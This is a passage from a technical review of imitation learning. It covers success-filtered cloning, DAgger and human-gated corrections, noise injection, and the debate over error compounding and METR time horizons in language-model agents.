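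In this data, a correction immediately follows every mistake. In real recordings, a person may take twenty steps to notice an error or may never notice it. Bedi's dropped objects, which nobody corrected, lowered success, so the benefit seems to come from the corrections. A filter that scores whole runs discards those corrections along with the mistakes.

### Lucky runs

Suppose demonstrators choose between a safe action, which always returns 4, and a gamble, which returns 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. Half choose each action, so 50% of runs return 4, 10% return 10 and 40% return 0. A builder ranks the runs by return, keeps the top ones and trains a clone that exactly reproduces the mix of actions in those runs.

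| Runs kept | Average return of kept runs | Share of gambles among them | Average return of the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 50% | 3 |
| Top 60% | 5 | 17% | 3.67 |
| Top 30% | 6 | 33% | 3.33 |
| Top 20% | 7 | 50% | 3 |
| Top 10% | 10 | 100% | 2 |

Always playing safe would average 4. A mild filter helps because it removes the lost gambles. As the filter gets stricter, it also removes safe runs but keeps every winning gamble, so the data looks better while the clone gets worse. More data wouldn't help, because the top tenth of a million runs would also consist of winning gambles.

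Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, analyze this problem for models that learn to predict actions from the state and the run's eventual outcome. A user then asks such a model for a good outcome, which has the same effect as cloning only the runs that ended that way. They prove that the model can reliably achieve an outcome if and only if

$$P(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1},\,\text{outcome}).$$

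We must not be able to infer anything from the outcome about how the environment responded to the actions. A return of 10 fails this condition because we can infer from it that the gamble won. Gambles always win in the filtered data, so no policy could produce that data in the real environment.

One remedy is to group runs by what the demonstrator did, ignoring chance events, and score each run by its group's average result. In the example, every gamble would score 2 and every safe run 4. On a version of the puzzle game 2048 where the best possible score is 1, this raised the result from 0.57 to 0.81, and in Connect Four against an opponent who plays partly at random, from 0.80 to 0.99. The averages must include the lost gambles, so a builder who has already deleted the failed runs can't use this method.

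Even a little randomness can be enough to cause trouble. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give an example in which one action always returns $1-\kappa$, while another returns 1 with probability $\kappa$ and otherwise 0. With $\kappa$ at 1%, a clone of the runs that returned 1 always takes the second action and averages 0.01 instead of 0.99. In general, they prove that the clone falls short of the return it aims for by at most

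$$\kappa\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\Big)T^2 ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest chance that the environment departs from its usual response at a step, and $\alpha$ is the smallest probability, over starting states, that a demonstrator's run reaches that return. The rarer the target, the more of the runs that reach it may owe this to luck.

If the environment is fully predictable, $\kappa$ is 0 and luck is no longer a problem, but selecting whole runs can still require an enormous amount of data. In another of their examples, each point earned on the better of two routes requires an action that demonstrators choose only 10% of the time, and only totals above $T/2$ distinguish that route from the worse one. Finding a run with such a total takes on the order of $10^{T/2}$ runs, or 100,000 for a task of ten steps. Methods that estimate the value of each action separately avoid needing so much data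 because they can combine the good parts of different runs, including a good beginning from a run that ended badly, which a filter on whole runs would discard.

### Filtering on success

Yes-or-no success is a safer criterion than a high return. Consider one state, and let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that a demonstrator takes action $a$ there. Let $Q(a)$ be the chance that the run succeeds if the demonstrators carry on as usual afterwards. Their success rate from this state is the average of $Q$ over their actions, $\mathbb{E}[Q]$. By Bayes' rule, action $a$ makes up a share $\pi(a)Q(a)/\mathbb{E}[Q]$ of the choices in successful runs. If the clone reproduces these shares exactly, and the demonstrators' usual behavior follows, the chance of success is

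$$\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)\,Q(a)}{\mathbb{E}[Q]}\,Q(a) \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[Q^2]}{\mathbb{E}[Q]} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[Q].$$

The inequality holds because $\mathbb{E}[Q^2]-\mathbb{E}[Q]^2$ is the variance of $Q$, which is never negative. If demonstrators choose equally often between two actions, one that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 20% of the time, filtering raises the success rate from 50% to 68%.

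*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that this extends to tasks with many steps. When the clone uses the filtered probabilities throughout, its success rate from every state rises by at least the fraction $\mathrm{Var}(Q)/\mathbb{E}[Q]^2$. The gain is small when the choice of action makes little difference to success. With two equally common actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, filtering raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, a hundredth of the gain from always choosing the better action.

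Filtering also can't fully overcome a strong tendency among demonstrators to choose a bad action. In a third example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, again with $\kappa$ at 1%, only 1% of demonstrators choose an action that succeeds 99% of the time, while the rest choose one that succeeds 1% of the time. Filtering on success raises the clone's success rate from about 2% to 50%, but the clone still chooses the bad action half the time.

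The top-tenth filter in the gambling example also obeys the inequality if success means a return of 10. The clone's chance of getting 10 rose from 10% to 20%. The harm came from treating that chance as a measure of the average return. A builder can get a guarantee for the average itself by keeping each run with a probability proportional to its return. This would keep every winning gamble and 40% of the safe runs, and the clone would average 3.33. Keeping the top 60% gives 3.67, so a well-chosen cutoff can do better than the method with the guarantee. Russo found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 actions, where moderately high cutoffs worked best, but very high ones favored erratic actions and made the clone worse than the demonstrators.

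Successful runs include few of the states that follow bad luck, so a clone trained on them has little data for those states and may not learn the right action probabilities there. Yet it will reach those states more often than the recordings suggest. Russo shows that this mismatch disappears when each action fully determines the next state, as when a language model writes an answer without outside input. It can remain for an agent whose commands have unpredictable results.

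### Too many easy tasks

The inequality applies to each situation separately, so filtering can still change the mix of tasks in the dataset. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the expert solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Keeping only the successes reduces hard tasks from 50% of the data to 10%.

*Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studied this in WebShop, a simulated store with more than a million real products. An agent receives a request, such as a white t-shirt in size medium for under 40 dollars, and has to find and buy a matching item. The expert, GPT-4, succeeded in 4,106 of 11,338 runs. The learner, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, first cloned those successful runs. Repeated rounds of rejection sampling then added the learner's own successes to its training data. Roughly half of the tasks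 that GPT-4 had failed still remained unsolved.

On many of these tasks, the learner bought something from the first page of results even when nothing there matched. It had not learned to click to the next page or go back and search again. GPT-4 often did both in runs that failed for another reason, but the filter removed those runs, and the easy tasks that remained rarely require this skill.

Lan and colleagues recover the useful parts of failed runs by letting the learner take over at up to five evenly spaced points in each expert run. If the learner succeeds from a later point but not from the start, the expert's actions up to that point helped, and the learner trains on them. If it succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the expert probably made a mistake in between. The learner then trains on a way to recover from the later point, if any attempt has found one, but not on the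 actions that led there.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed. The smaller WebShop dataset has 2,835 expert runs, of which 1,045 succeeded. ScienceWorld is a text-based simulation of science tasks that take about 20 steps, and 1,489 of its 2,120 expert runs succeeded.

| Training | WebShop, large | WebShop, small | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone all expert runs | 37.2 | 39.6 | 53.0 |
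| Clone successful expert runs | 46.4 | 39.6 | 61.0 |
| Rejection sampling, six attempts per task | 53.6 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
| Useful parts of failed runs added | 58.4 | 46.8 | 68.5 |

GPT-4 completed 35.6% of the WebShop tasks. Adding runs by the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the learner's success rate further, to 62.0% with the large dataset and 50.0% with the small one, but the learner trained with these added runs also made more attempts per task.

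Cloning entire failed runs was harmful on two of the three datasets, so filtering on success was better than not filtering. Separating useful actions from harmful ones brought a further gain, but this requires an environment that can restart from any recorded state, which is easy in a simulated store and often impossible on a live website.

### Whether to keep failed runs

Other tests on language-model agents have given conflicting results on whether removing failed runs helps. *Terminal-World* (2026) describes agents trained on 5,700 command-line runs by a stronger model. Keeping only the successes left 2,300 runs, so the researchers also trained agents on 2,300 runs not filtered by success, to compare equal amounts of data. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 10.1% when trained only on successes and 12.4% when trained on the mixed data. The 14-billion-parameter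 agent scored 15.7% and 18.0%, respectively. The researchers suggest that failed runs cover harder tasks and include more recoveries from mistakes. But the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so each difference is about two tasks.

In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), by contrast, removing failed runs from a set of 35,100 left the score almost unchanged, at 56.4 compared with 56.0. On a harder set of 7,100, it raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4, despite removing half the data. These differences are also small, given a reported spread of 2 to 3 points. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains agents to run machine-learning experiments, training only on runs that beat a baseline worked better than training on all of them.

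A run's final result may be a poor guide to its value as a demonstration. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares filtering by result with filtering by behavior, for agents that train other models. Filtering by behavior gave a higher overall score, 30.66 compared with 26.13, and produced an agent that completed at least one successful training run in all 12 test settings instead of 10. However, filtering by result improved performance in eight settings, compared with seven for filtering by behavior. The instructions for the automatic reviewer in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) similarly allow an unfinished run to stay in the dataset if the agent stopped honestly at an obstacle it couldn't overcome.

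### Trading quality against coverage

Whether filtering helps depends partly on how much data is left. In Lan and colleagues' large WebShop dataset, dropping the failures raised the clone's success by 9 points. In the small one, it made no difference, perhaps because the loss of data canceled the gain in quality. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) describes a similar trade-off for agents that learn the strategy game StarCraft II from recorded games. Keeping only top-tier games left fewer examples and hurt generalization. Training on all the games first and then fine-tuning on the top-tier ones generalized better than training on either set alone. This order also fits the math experiments, where light fine-tuning could not add error correction to a model that had seen only clean solutions.

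The other deciding factor is how often the learner will leave the states that the filtered runs cover. Filtering out the recoveries does little harm if it almost never does, but a learner that makes frequent mistakes needs those examples, even if they come from less skilled people.

A filter on whole runs keeps or drops each state together with the action taken there, but the clone needs examples of good actions in bad states too. *LLM4Cov* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) selects states and actions separately. The learner is an agent that writes programs to test hardware designs, and a simulator measures how much of the design each program exercises. The learner writes several drafts, and the researchers keep the worst one. A model then proposes repairs, and the learner trains on the repair that improves the draft most. With the same number of simulator runs and training examples, starting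 from the worst drafts produced better agents than starting from the best, middling or random ones.

The finished 4-billion-parameter agent reached the required level on 69.2% of designs, compared with 63.9% for the 30-billion-parameter model that supplied its early repairs. The simulator could score every proposed repair automatically. Without such a score, an expert has to look at the bad state and say what to do next.

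## Asking the expert for corrections in the learner's own situations

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, trains the learner on the expert's answers. The learner performs the task and gets into difficulty through its own mistakes, and the expert gives the right action for every state it reached. Ross and colleagues introduced the method in 2011, in the same paper as the bound for recoverable tasks.

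### How DAgger works

Training goes through these steps:

1. Record the expert doing the task and clone the recordings to get a first policy.
2. Run the current policy. At each step, the expert's action takes effect with probability $\beta$ and the learner's action otherwise. Lower $\beta$ toward zero from round to round.
3. For every state in these runs, record the action the expert would choose, whoever was in control.
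4. Add these pairs to the data from all earlier rounds and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

Sharing control in step 2 is optional. It helps when the first policies are so poor that they mostly visit states a better policy would never reach. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the expert controls only the first round, often works best.

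Keeping the data from earlier rounds stops the learner from swinging between opposite mistakes. Suppose a policy drifts to the left edge of the road, where the expert always steers right. A policy trained only on those corrections would steer right everywhere and end up at the right edge, and training only on the next round's corrections would send it back to the left. When the learner trains on all the rounds together, it has to find a single policy that fits both edges and the middle. Each new round also makes up a smaller share of the data, so successive policies differ less and less.

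In Kääriäinen's sequence, the clone repeated its own wrong symbols because its training inputs had all been correct. Under DAgger, the expert writes 0 even after a wrong 1, so the clone can learn that the previous symbol doesn't matter. If it still errs 1% of the time, it makes about 1 mistake in 100 symbols instead of 28.7.

### What "no regret" adds to the guarantee

Handing control from the expert to the learner one step at a time gave the bound $J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon'$, where $u$ is the recoverability and $\varepsilon'$ is the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself. Minimizing $\varepsilon'$ directly is hard because any change to the policy also changes the states in which we measure its errors.

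Ross and colleagues treat training as a game of $N$ rounds. In round $i$, the learner commits to a policy $\pi_i$ and only then finds out which states it leads to. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the average error of a policy $\pi$ in those states. A training method has no regret if its policies do as well, on average over many rounds, as the best single policy one could have picked with hindsight:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\underbrace{\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)}_{\varepsilon_N}\;+\;\gamma_N,\qquad \gamma_N\to 0 .$$

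When the learner controls the runs, the left-hand side averages each policy's error in the states that this same policy reached. At least one of the $N$ policies is no worse than the average, so its $\varepsilon'$ is at most $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$. Putting this into the earlier bound gives

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+uT\,(\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N).$$

If the expert shares control in the early rounds, an extra term appears, but it vanishes as $\beta$ falls and the rounds accumulate.

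Retraining on all the data is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. $\gamma_N$ then shrinks roughly as $1/N$, and after about $uT$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, it contributes only a constant to the extra cost. With $u=2$, $T=100$ and $\varepsilon_N=1\%$, the extra cost is at most 2 plus that constant. For a clone with 1% error on the expert's states, the quadratic bound is 100. The loss of a deep network isn't convex, so for most modern learners this result gives reason to expect improvement but doesn't guarantee it.

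The guarantee also depends on a small $\varepsilon_N$, the error of the best policy in the learner's class on all the states collected, including those that bad early policies reached. If no policy in the class can match the expert in all of these states, $\varepsilon_N$ stays large no matter how many rounds one runs.

### Tests on two games and handwriting

The first test used the racing game Super Tux Kart and, as in Bagnell's account, a linear model that learned to steer from a person. The track floats in space, so a kart that leaves it falls. Each of 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 labeled images. Extra laps did not help cloning because the expert's laps were very similar and showed little about how to recover from mistakes. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method that adds each new policy to a random mixture of the old ones, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after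 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

The expert in Super Mario Bros. was a planning program that could simulate exactly what its actions would do. The learner saw only features of the screen and recent actions, and chose which of four buttons to press. A clone of the expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and never had to start from a standstill. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the expert's answers then taught them to get free. On stages about 4,250 units long, they traveled 2,980 units on average when the expert controlled only the first round, and 3,030 when its share of control halved every round. Ross and colleagues suggest that occasional expert actions freed Mario, which produced more varied data. When the expert's share fell by only a tenth per round, learning was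 much slower.

The third test was reading handwritten words one letter at a time, using the guess at the previous letter as one input. A model that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. Accuracy was 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is modest because only a small part of the input depends on the learner's own output.

These experiments favored interaction in two ways. The learners were linear, so they probably could not represent their experts. DAgger also used 100,000 labeled states in Mario, which a program can easily label but is far too many for most people to label.

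### Learning what each mistake costs

DAgger gives every disagreement with the expert the same weight. Suppose a learner is too simple to handle both gentle bends and a bend at a cliff edge, and each run contains two gentle bends and one at the cliff. The penalty for a mistake is 1 on a gentle bend and 50 at the cliff. DAgger selects the policy that drives off the cliff over the one that fails on the gentle bends, because it disagrees with the expert once per run instead of twice.

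Ross and Bagnell (2014) add in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* that going over the cliff at once could make the expert easy to imitate, since the expert would go straight from then on. Their remedy is AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), in which the learner runs until a random moment, tries an action, and hands control to the expert for the rest of the run. The cost from that moment on becomes the label for the action. With enough labels, the learner can pick the action with the lowest predicted cost. In the example, it would accept two small mistakes to avoid the large one.

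In AggreVaTe's guarantee, the error is the average extra cost of the learner's choices, so the separate factor $u$ disappears. However, the labels take a lot of work to collect, because unless the expert can estimate future costs directly, it has to finish the task to give one number for one action.

The labels are also chosen as if the expert will be in control afterwards, so they can be wrong for a learner that can't do what the expert does. Ross and Bagnell describe a short, narrow road between cliffs and a longer, safe one. Suppose the expert's cost is 10 on the short road and 20 on the long one, but the learner would fall off the short road half the time, at a cost of 100. The learner's average cost on the short road is then 55. AggreVaTe still trains it to take that road, because the method compares the expert's costs. DAgger has the same problem, since the expert's advice at the junction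 is to take the short road. One could measure costs with the learner in control, as the older method SEARN does in its original form, but this can be impractical in imitation learning.

### People give worse answers when they are not in control

DAgger requires the expert to say what action they would take without seeing its effect. Programs can do this perfectly. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people can. Ten participants taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations for one policy and corrected 40 of the robot's own runs for the other. To correct a run, they watched it at half speed and used a mouse to show how the robot should have moved.

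The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained with corrections. When five participants later tried to reproduce their own controller movements in the correction interface, their attempts had a correlation with the original movements of 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending or retracting the arm. The robot's mistakes also led to states that needed harder maneuvers, such as backing up, and policies trained with corrections predicted unseen labels less accurately. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the lower success rate came from poor corrections rather than harder states.

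Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, explain why sharing control between a person and the learner doesn't solve the problem. If the steering wheel works only some of the time, the car seems to respond late, and people overcorrect. In the paper's human-gated version of DAgger, the learner drives until a person judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes full control, drives back to safety and hands control back to the learner. The method adds only the person's actions during these takeovers to the dataset.

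One experiment compared cloning alone, DAgger and the human-gated method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. All three methods started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 expert actions, and each could use up to 10,000 more. In the first 5,000 recorded samples of test driving, about a kilometer, the policy trained by cloning alone left the road six times and had one collision. DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision over a similar distance, and the human-gated policy did neither. These counts are too small to rank the two interactive methods. In simulation, the human-gated method learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became erratic in later rounds, when the person had less control.

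Takeovers help a learner recover from mistakes more than they help it avoid them, because the person's data begins after the learner has already gone wrong. The action that caused the trouble may never receive a corrective label. DAgger's guarantee doesn't directly apply, because it assumes the expert labels all the states the learner visits. Takeovers also require a person who can recognize danger and react in time. *BlenDAgger* (2026) describes combining the person's corrections with the policy's actions instead of switching control between them.

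### Saving the expert's time

Intervening rarely saves an expert little time if they still have to watch every run for problems. In robot-gated methods, the learner determines when to request help from the expert. EnsembleDAgger, which Kelly and colleagues build on, trains several networks on the same data and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The learner acts only when this uncertainty is below a threshold.

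That threshold is hard to choose in advance, so Kelly and colleagues estimate it by recording the learner's doubt each time a person takes over and averaging the last quarter of the values. In simulation, the finished policy had 12 times as many collisions per meter and left the road 20 times as often when it started from states above this threshold as when it started from states below it. They used the threshold to evaluate the policy, and suggest that it could later be used to decide when a more cautious controller should take over.

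Disagreement among the networks is a poor guide to errors they all share. If they have all learned to brake when the dashboard light is on, they may all make the same wrong prediction about a pedestrian. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) therefore uses risk as well as novelty to decide when to request limited expert help. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that fewer interventions may reduce costs, but withholding necessary help can undermine safety or leave the task unfinished.

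### Recovery data without a live expert

If we can predict the learner's mistakes, we can collect examples of how to recover from them in advance. Pomerleau did this in software by shifting road images. Cameras mounted to the left and right of the normal viewpoint do the same with real images, as long as the engineers change each steering label to one that brings the car back. Both methods depend on a formula for the corrected action, and images from a few fixed positions cover only a narrow range of errors.

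Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, instead disturb the expert during the demonstration, as Zhang and colleagues later did in their work on smooth control systems. DART's contribution is a way to choose the noise. A first policy learns from some demonstrations, and further demonstrations show how its actions differ from the expert's. The computer then adds noise of the same size and in the same directions:

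$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1T\,\mathbb E\sum_{t}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\!\top}.$$

When the expert chooses from a set of commands, the computer replaces some of them with others picked at random, at the same rate that the learner disagrees with the expert on recorded steps. If they disagree on 5% of the steps, the computer replaces 5% of the expert's commands. The learner's errors may accumulate in use, so the operator can raise this rate.

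DART matched DAgger on four simulated walking and running bodies. On the humanoid, it needed a third of DAgger's computing time, and the expert still earned 95% of its normal reward with noise added to its actions during data collection. DAgger's early policies earned over 80% less than the expert, which could mean many falls on a real robot. Adding equal noise in all directions worked less well than DART, so choosing the noise carefully mattered.

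In a test with four human operators, a robot had to push groceries aside to reach a mustard bottle. Policies trained on 40 ordinary demonstrations succeeded 49% of the time. When 30 of the 40 included noise, success rose to 79%, but only to 72% with twice as much noise, perhaps because the stronger noise made the robot harder to control. The test did not include DAgger.

Laskey and colleagues also prove that noise tightens a bound on covariate shift whenever the learner makes any errors. However, the bound is finite with noise and infinite without it, because a noise-free deterministic expert never takes the learner's wrong actions, so the proof doesn't show how much noise helps. The proof also assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert behaves. Noise can only reveal states that small disturbances reach, so a software agent's 30 turns on the wrong file would be hard to produce this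 way.

### When more corrections do not help

DAgger's guarantee is no better than the quadratic bound if mistakes cannot be undone. For example, an expert's correction at the edge of a cliff would help, but DAgger can collect it only by letting the learner drive there, and the learner may go over before it can be trained on the correction. A person who takes over in time can prevent the fall.

Corrections can also lead a limited learner to a worse policy than demonstrations would. Laskey and colleagues prove this with a robot that chooses left or right three times but can only learn to always go left or always go right. The expert chooses left first, but a robot that tries to go left slips to the right side with probability one quarter. The expert then keeps choosing left on the left side and right on the right side.

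Always going left is better, with an average of 0.5 disagreements per run compared with 1 for always going right. With enough demonstrations, cloning learns to do this. But if more than three quarters of DAgger's initial demonstrations include a slip, its first policy always goes right. Every later run then reaches the right-hand side, where the expert answers left once and right twice, so the majority answer keeps DAgger on the worse policy. The chance that this many demonstrations include a slip is 25% with one demonstration, 1.6% with five and 0.04% with ten.

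The no-regret guarantee still holds here, because always going right is the best available policy on the states that DAgger collected, even with an error of one third. In a related simulation by Laskey and colleagues, the learner had to steer with a single linear rule. The demonstrations stayed in a region where such a rule worked, but DAgger also led the learner into a region where its mass was four times as large, and training failed to find one rule that worked in both. A more flexible learner could avoid both failures, although it might need more data.

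Expert corrections can even repeat the original problem. Zeng and colleagues corrected policies for the simulated table-assembly task in three rounds, adding 40 takeovers each time. The corrections mainly fixed missed insertions and poor screwing, but the robot still repeatedly aligned with the table leg without grasping it. This behavior came from an expert whose actions depended on its memory, and the same expert supplied the corrections.

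### Does interaction beat cloning?

If the learner can represent a deterministic expert, DAgger has no general advantage, according to the worst-case result of Foster and colleagues. They compare the two methods by the number of runs $n$ in which the expert labels every state. Up to constants, the extra costs are at most

$$\text{DAgger: } \frac{uT\log|\Pi|}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{cloning with log loss: } \frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

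where $R$ is the largest possible total cost of a run. If every step can cost up to 1, then $R=T$, and the two bounds are equal at $u=1$. For a task that only succeeds or fails, $R=1$, and cloning has the better bound unless $u$ is below $1/T$.

An experiment by Laskey and colleagues on 100 random grid worlds fits the theory. DAgger clearly beat cloning when the learner was a linear model that could not represent the expert. When the learner was a decision tree up to 100 levels deep, both methods reached the expert's performance equally fast, even with errors in 30% of the labels. The original game results are compatible with the theory because they concern a different kind of learner. Song and colleagues trained large networks to copy a fully informed expert from images, but the networks lacked some of the expert's information, and DAgger again did better.

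If we count labeled states instead of runs, as Li and Zhang do, asking the expert may help even a learner that can represent the expert. Their hybrid method, Warm-Stagger, first rules out every policy that contradicts the recorded demonstrations, then runs the remaining policies and asks the expert about one state per run. Its guarantee is close to the better of the two guarantees for recordings alone and queries alone, and the method doesn't require knowing $R$ or $u$ in advance.

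In some tasks, combining the two sources works much better than using either alone. Li and Zhang simulate a walk along a cliff edge with 200 states, where any wrong action causes a permanent fall. On 8% of steps, the expert moves onto a safe slope with 1,000 states, from which the right action leads back to the edge. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, where a learner that doesn't know the way out stays until the run ends.

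The expert never enters the rest area, so a clone still did poorly after seeing about 80% of the slope. A learner that only queried the expert kept falling off the cliff and explored the edge slowly. The hybrid learned the edge from recordings, reached the rest area safely and asked the expert how to get out. After a single answer there, mistakes on the slope did far less harm. Starting with 800 recorded steps, the hybrid needed far fewer labels in total than either other method.

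On simulated robots, the hybrid did about as well as interactive labels alone when recorded and interactive labels cost the same. When interactive labels cost twice as much, the hybrid did better than either kind alone on all four tasks, provided a suitable share of the budget went to recordings. The actual cost of a correction depends on how people give it. Li and Zhang note that a short takeover may cost less than asking about each of its states separately.

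### Robots trained with human takeovers

Guo and colleagues compared ways of using takeovers on a real robot arm that had to insert USB, two-pin and three-pin plugs into a power strip. They first trained π0.5, a large pretrained robot policy, on five hours of demonstrations. Each method started from that policy and used two hours of human work, and each result comes from 30 attempts.

| Method | Success |
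|---|---|
| Original policy | 10.0% |
| Human-gated DAgger, retraining the large policy | 20.0% |
| HIL-SERL, reinforcement learning with human help | 3.3% |
| Small correction network, updated during the takeovers | 53.3% |

The correction network described earlier, which must not receive the large policy's action as input, improves after each run with a takeover, so the operator can see which errors remain and correct those next. Human-gated DAgger apparently had only one round of retraining, although it is meant to alternate between collecting corrections and training new policies. The experiment shows that fast updates can make good use of two hours of a person's time, but not how well human-gated DAgger would do over several rounds.

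Human operators slow down for fine adjustments during a takeover, and a learner that copies their speed becomes hesitant. Guo and colleagues therefore kept the operator's path but used the large policy's step length. In the simulated pad-placing task, this raised success from 77.5% to 95.0%.

They also tried takeovers with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model whose weights they could not change. After each takeover, a program recorded in the next prompt what the model had tried to do and where the operator took and returned control. Two or three takeovers at the same kind of failure often made it rare. On a simulated task of putting a mug into a microwave, success rose from 94.8% to 99.6%. The prompts could correct the positions the model aimed for, but not fine movements that need continuous adjustment.

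## Language-model agents trained on expert trajectories

Researchers can record thousands of runs from a language-model expert and query it about any state the learner reaches. They have used such experts to test whether cloned agents drift from the behavior they copy, as cloned driving models do, and whether corrections help. There is also a more general argument that errors must accumulate in any model that generates one token at a time, however it was trained.

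### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun of New York University and Meta made this argument in March 2023 at a public debate, NYU's *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023). Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n .$$

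With $e$ at 1%, the probability falls to one half after 69 tokens and to 0.004% after 1,000. With $e$ at 0.1%, it falls to one half after 693 tokens. Training can make $e$ smaller, but LeCun (2024) concludes in *Objective-Driven AI* that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The quadratic bound for cloning uses a similar first step, but it only requires the chance of at least one mistake to be at most $T\varepsilon$, which is true whether or not the mistakes are independent. LeCun's formula gives an exact probability, so it requires stronger assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error probability is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. A version of the slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* states only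 the second of these.

Whether an error can be undone depends on what counts as leaving the set of correct answers. If an answer leaves the set at its first false statement, $e$ might well be 1%, but the model can still correct the mistake later and finish with the right answer. If an answer leaves the set only when no continuation could correct it, errors are irreversible by definition, but $e$ is much smaller because a correction can follow almost any text.

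Miranda instead models an answer as either on track or off track, with probability $e$ of leaving the track and $r$ of returning to it at each step. In a long answer, the chance of being on track settles at $r/(r+e)$. With $e$ at 1% and $r$ at 10%, that is 91%, whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or 100,000. When $r$ is zero, the model reduces to LeCun's formula. Miranda proposes fitting both models to the success rates of systems that work with a strict checker, such as a program that verifies proofs.

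Commenters on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* had a similar dispute. One objected that models reasoning in writing can correct a wrong answer, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another replied that small differences between a model's text and human text still multiply, so a long enough text ends up far from any example the model was trained on. A third position was that this matters only if we want the model to reproduce a human text almost exactly, and that we would usually accept any of many sensible continuations.

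A prediction from the same discussion is that model output should stay grammatical at any length, because the internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text. Models should have more trouble with work such as scientific papers, where people publish the result and leave out the mistakes they corrected on the way. Pomerleau made the same point about recovery examples in driving.

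### What time horizons show

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

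Longer horizons don't by themselves contradict LeCun's formula. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps $H$ at which success falls to one half:

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{0.69}{e}.$$

Halving the error rate $e$ doubles the horizon. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step scores only slightly higher on a short test, but it can complete tasks twice as long. A steady fall in $e$ could therefore produce the growth that METR measured, even if no model recovered from a mistake.

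The length of the horizons is harder to explain that way. Suppose an agent writes a million tokens during a 27-hour task. To succeed half the time under LeCun's formula, it could make only one error per 1.4 million tokens. Agents run commands that fail and write code that fails its tests much more often than that. Most of these mistakes must be recoverable, so the formula's $e$ can only be the rate of the rare mistakes that are not.

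We can't tell from METR's measure how much of the progress came from fewer mistakes and how much from better recovery. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) makes a related distinction between METR's measure, which covers whole tasks and counts human time, and the chance of failing at each step. METR also tests finished models, whose developers usually combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning. The horizons are strong evidence that models that write one token at a time can do long tasks, but not evidence about cloning alone.

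The exact time horizons are also less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

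### How models behave after their own mistakes

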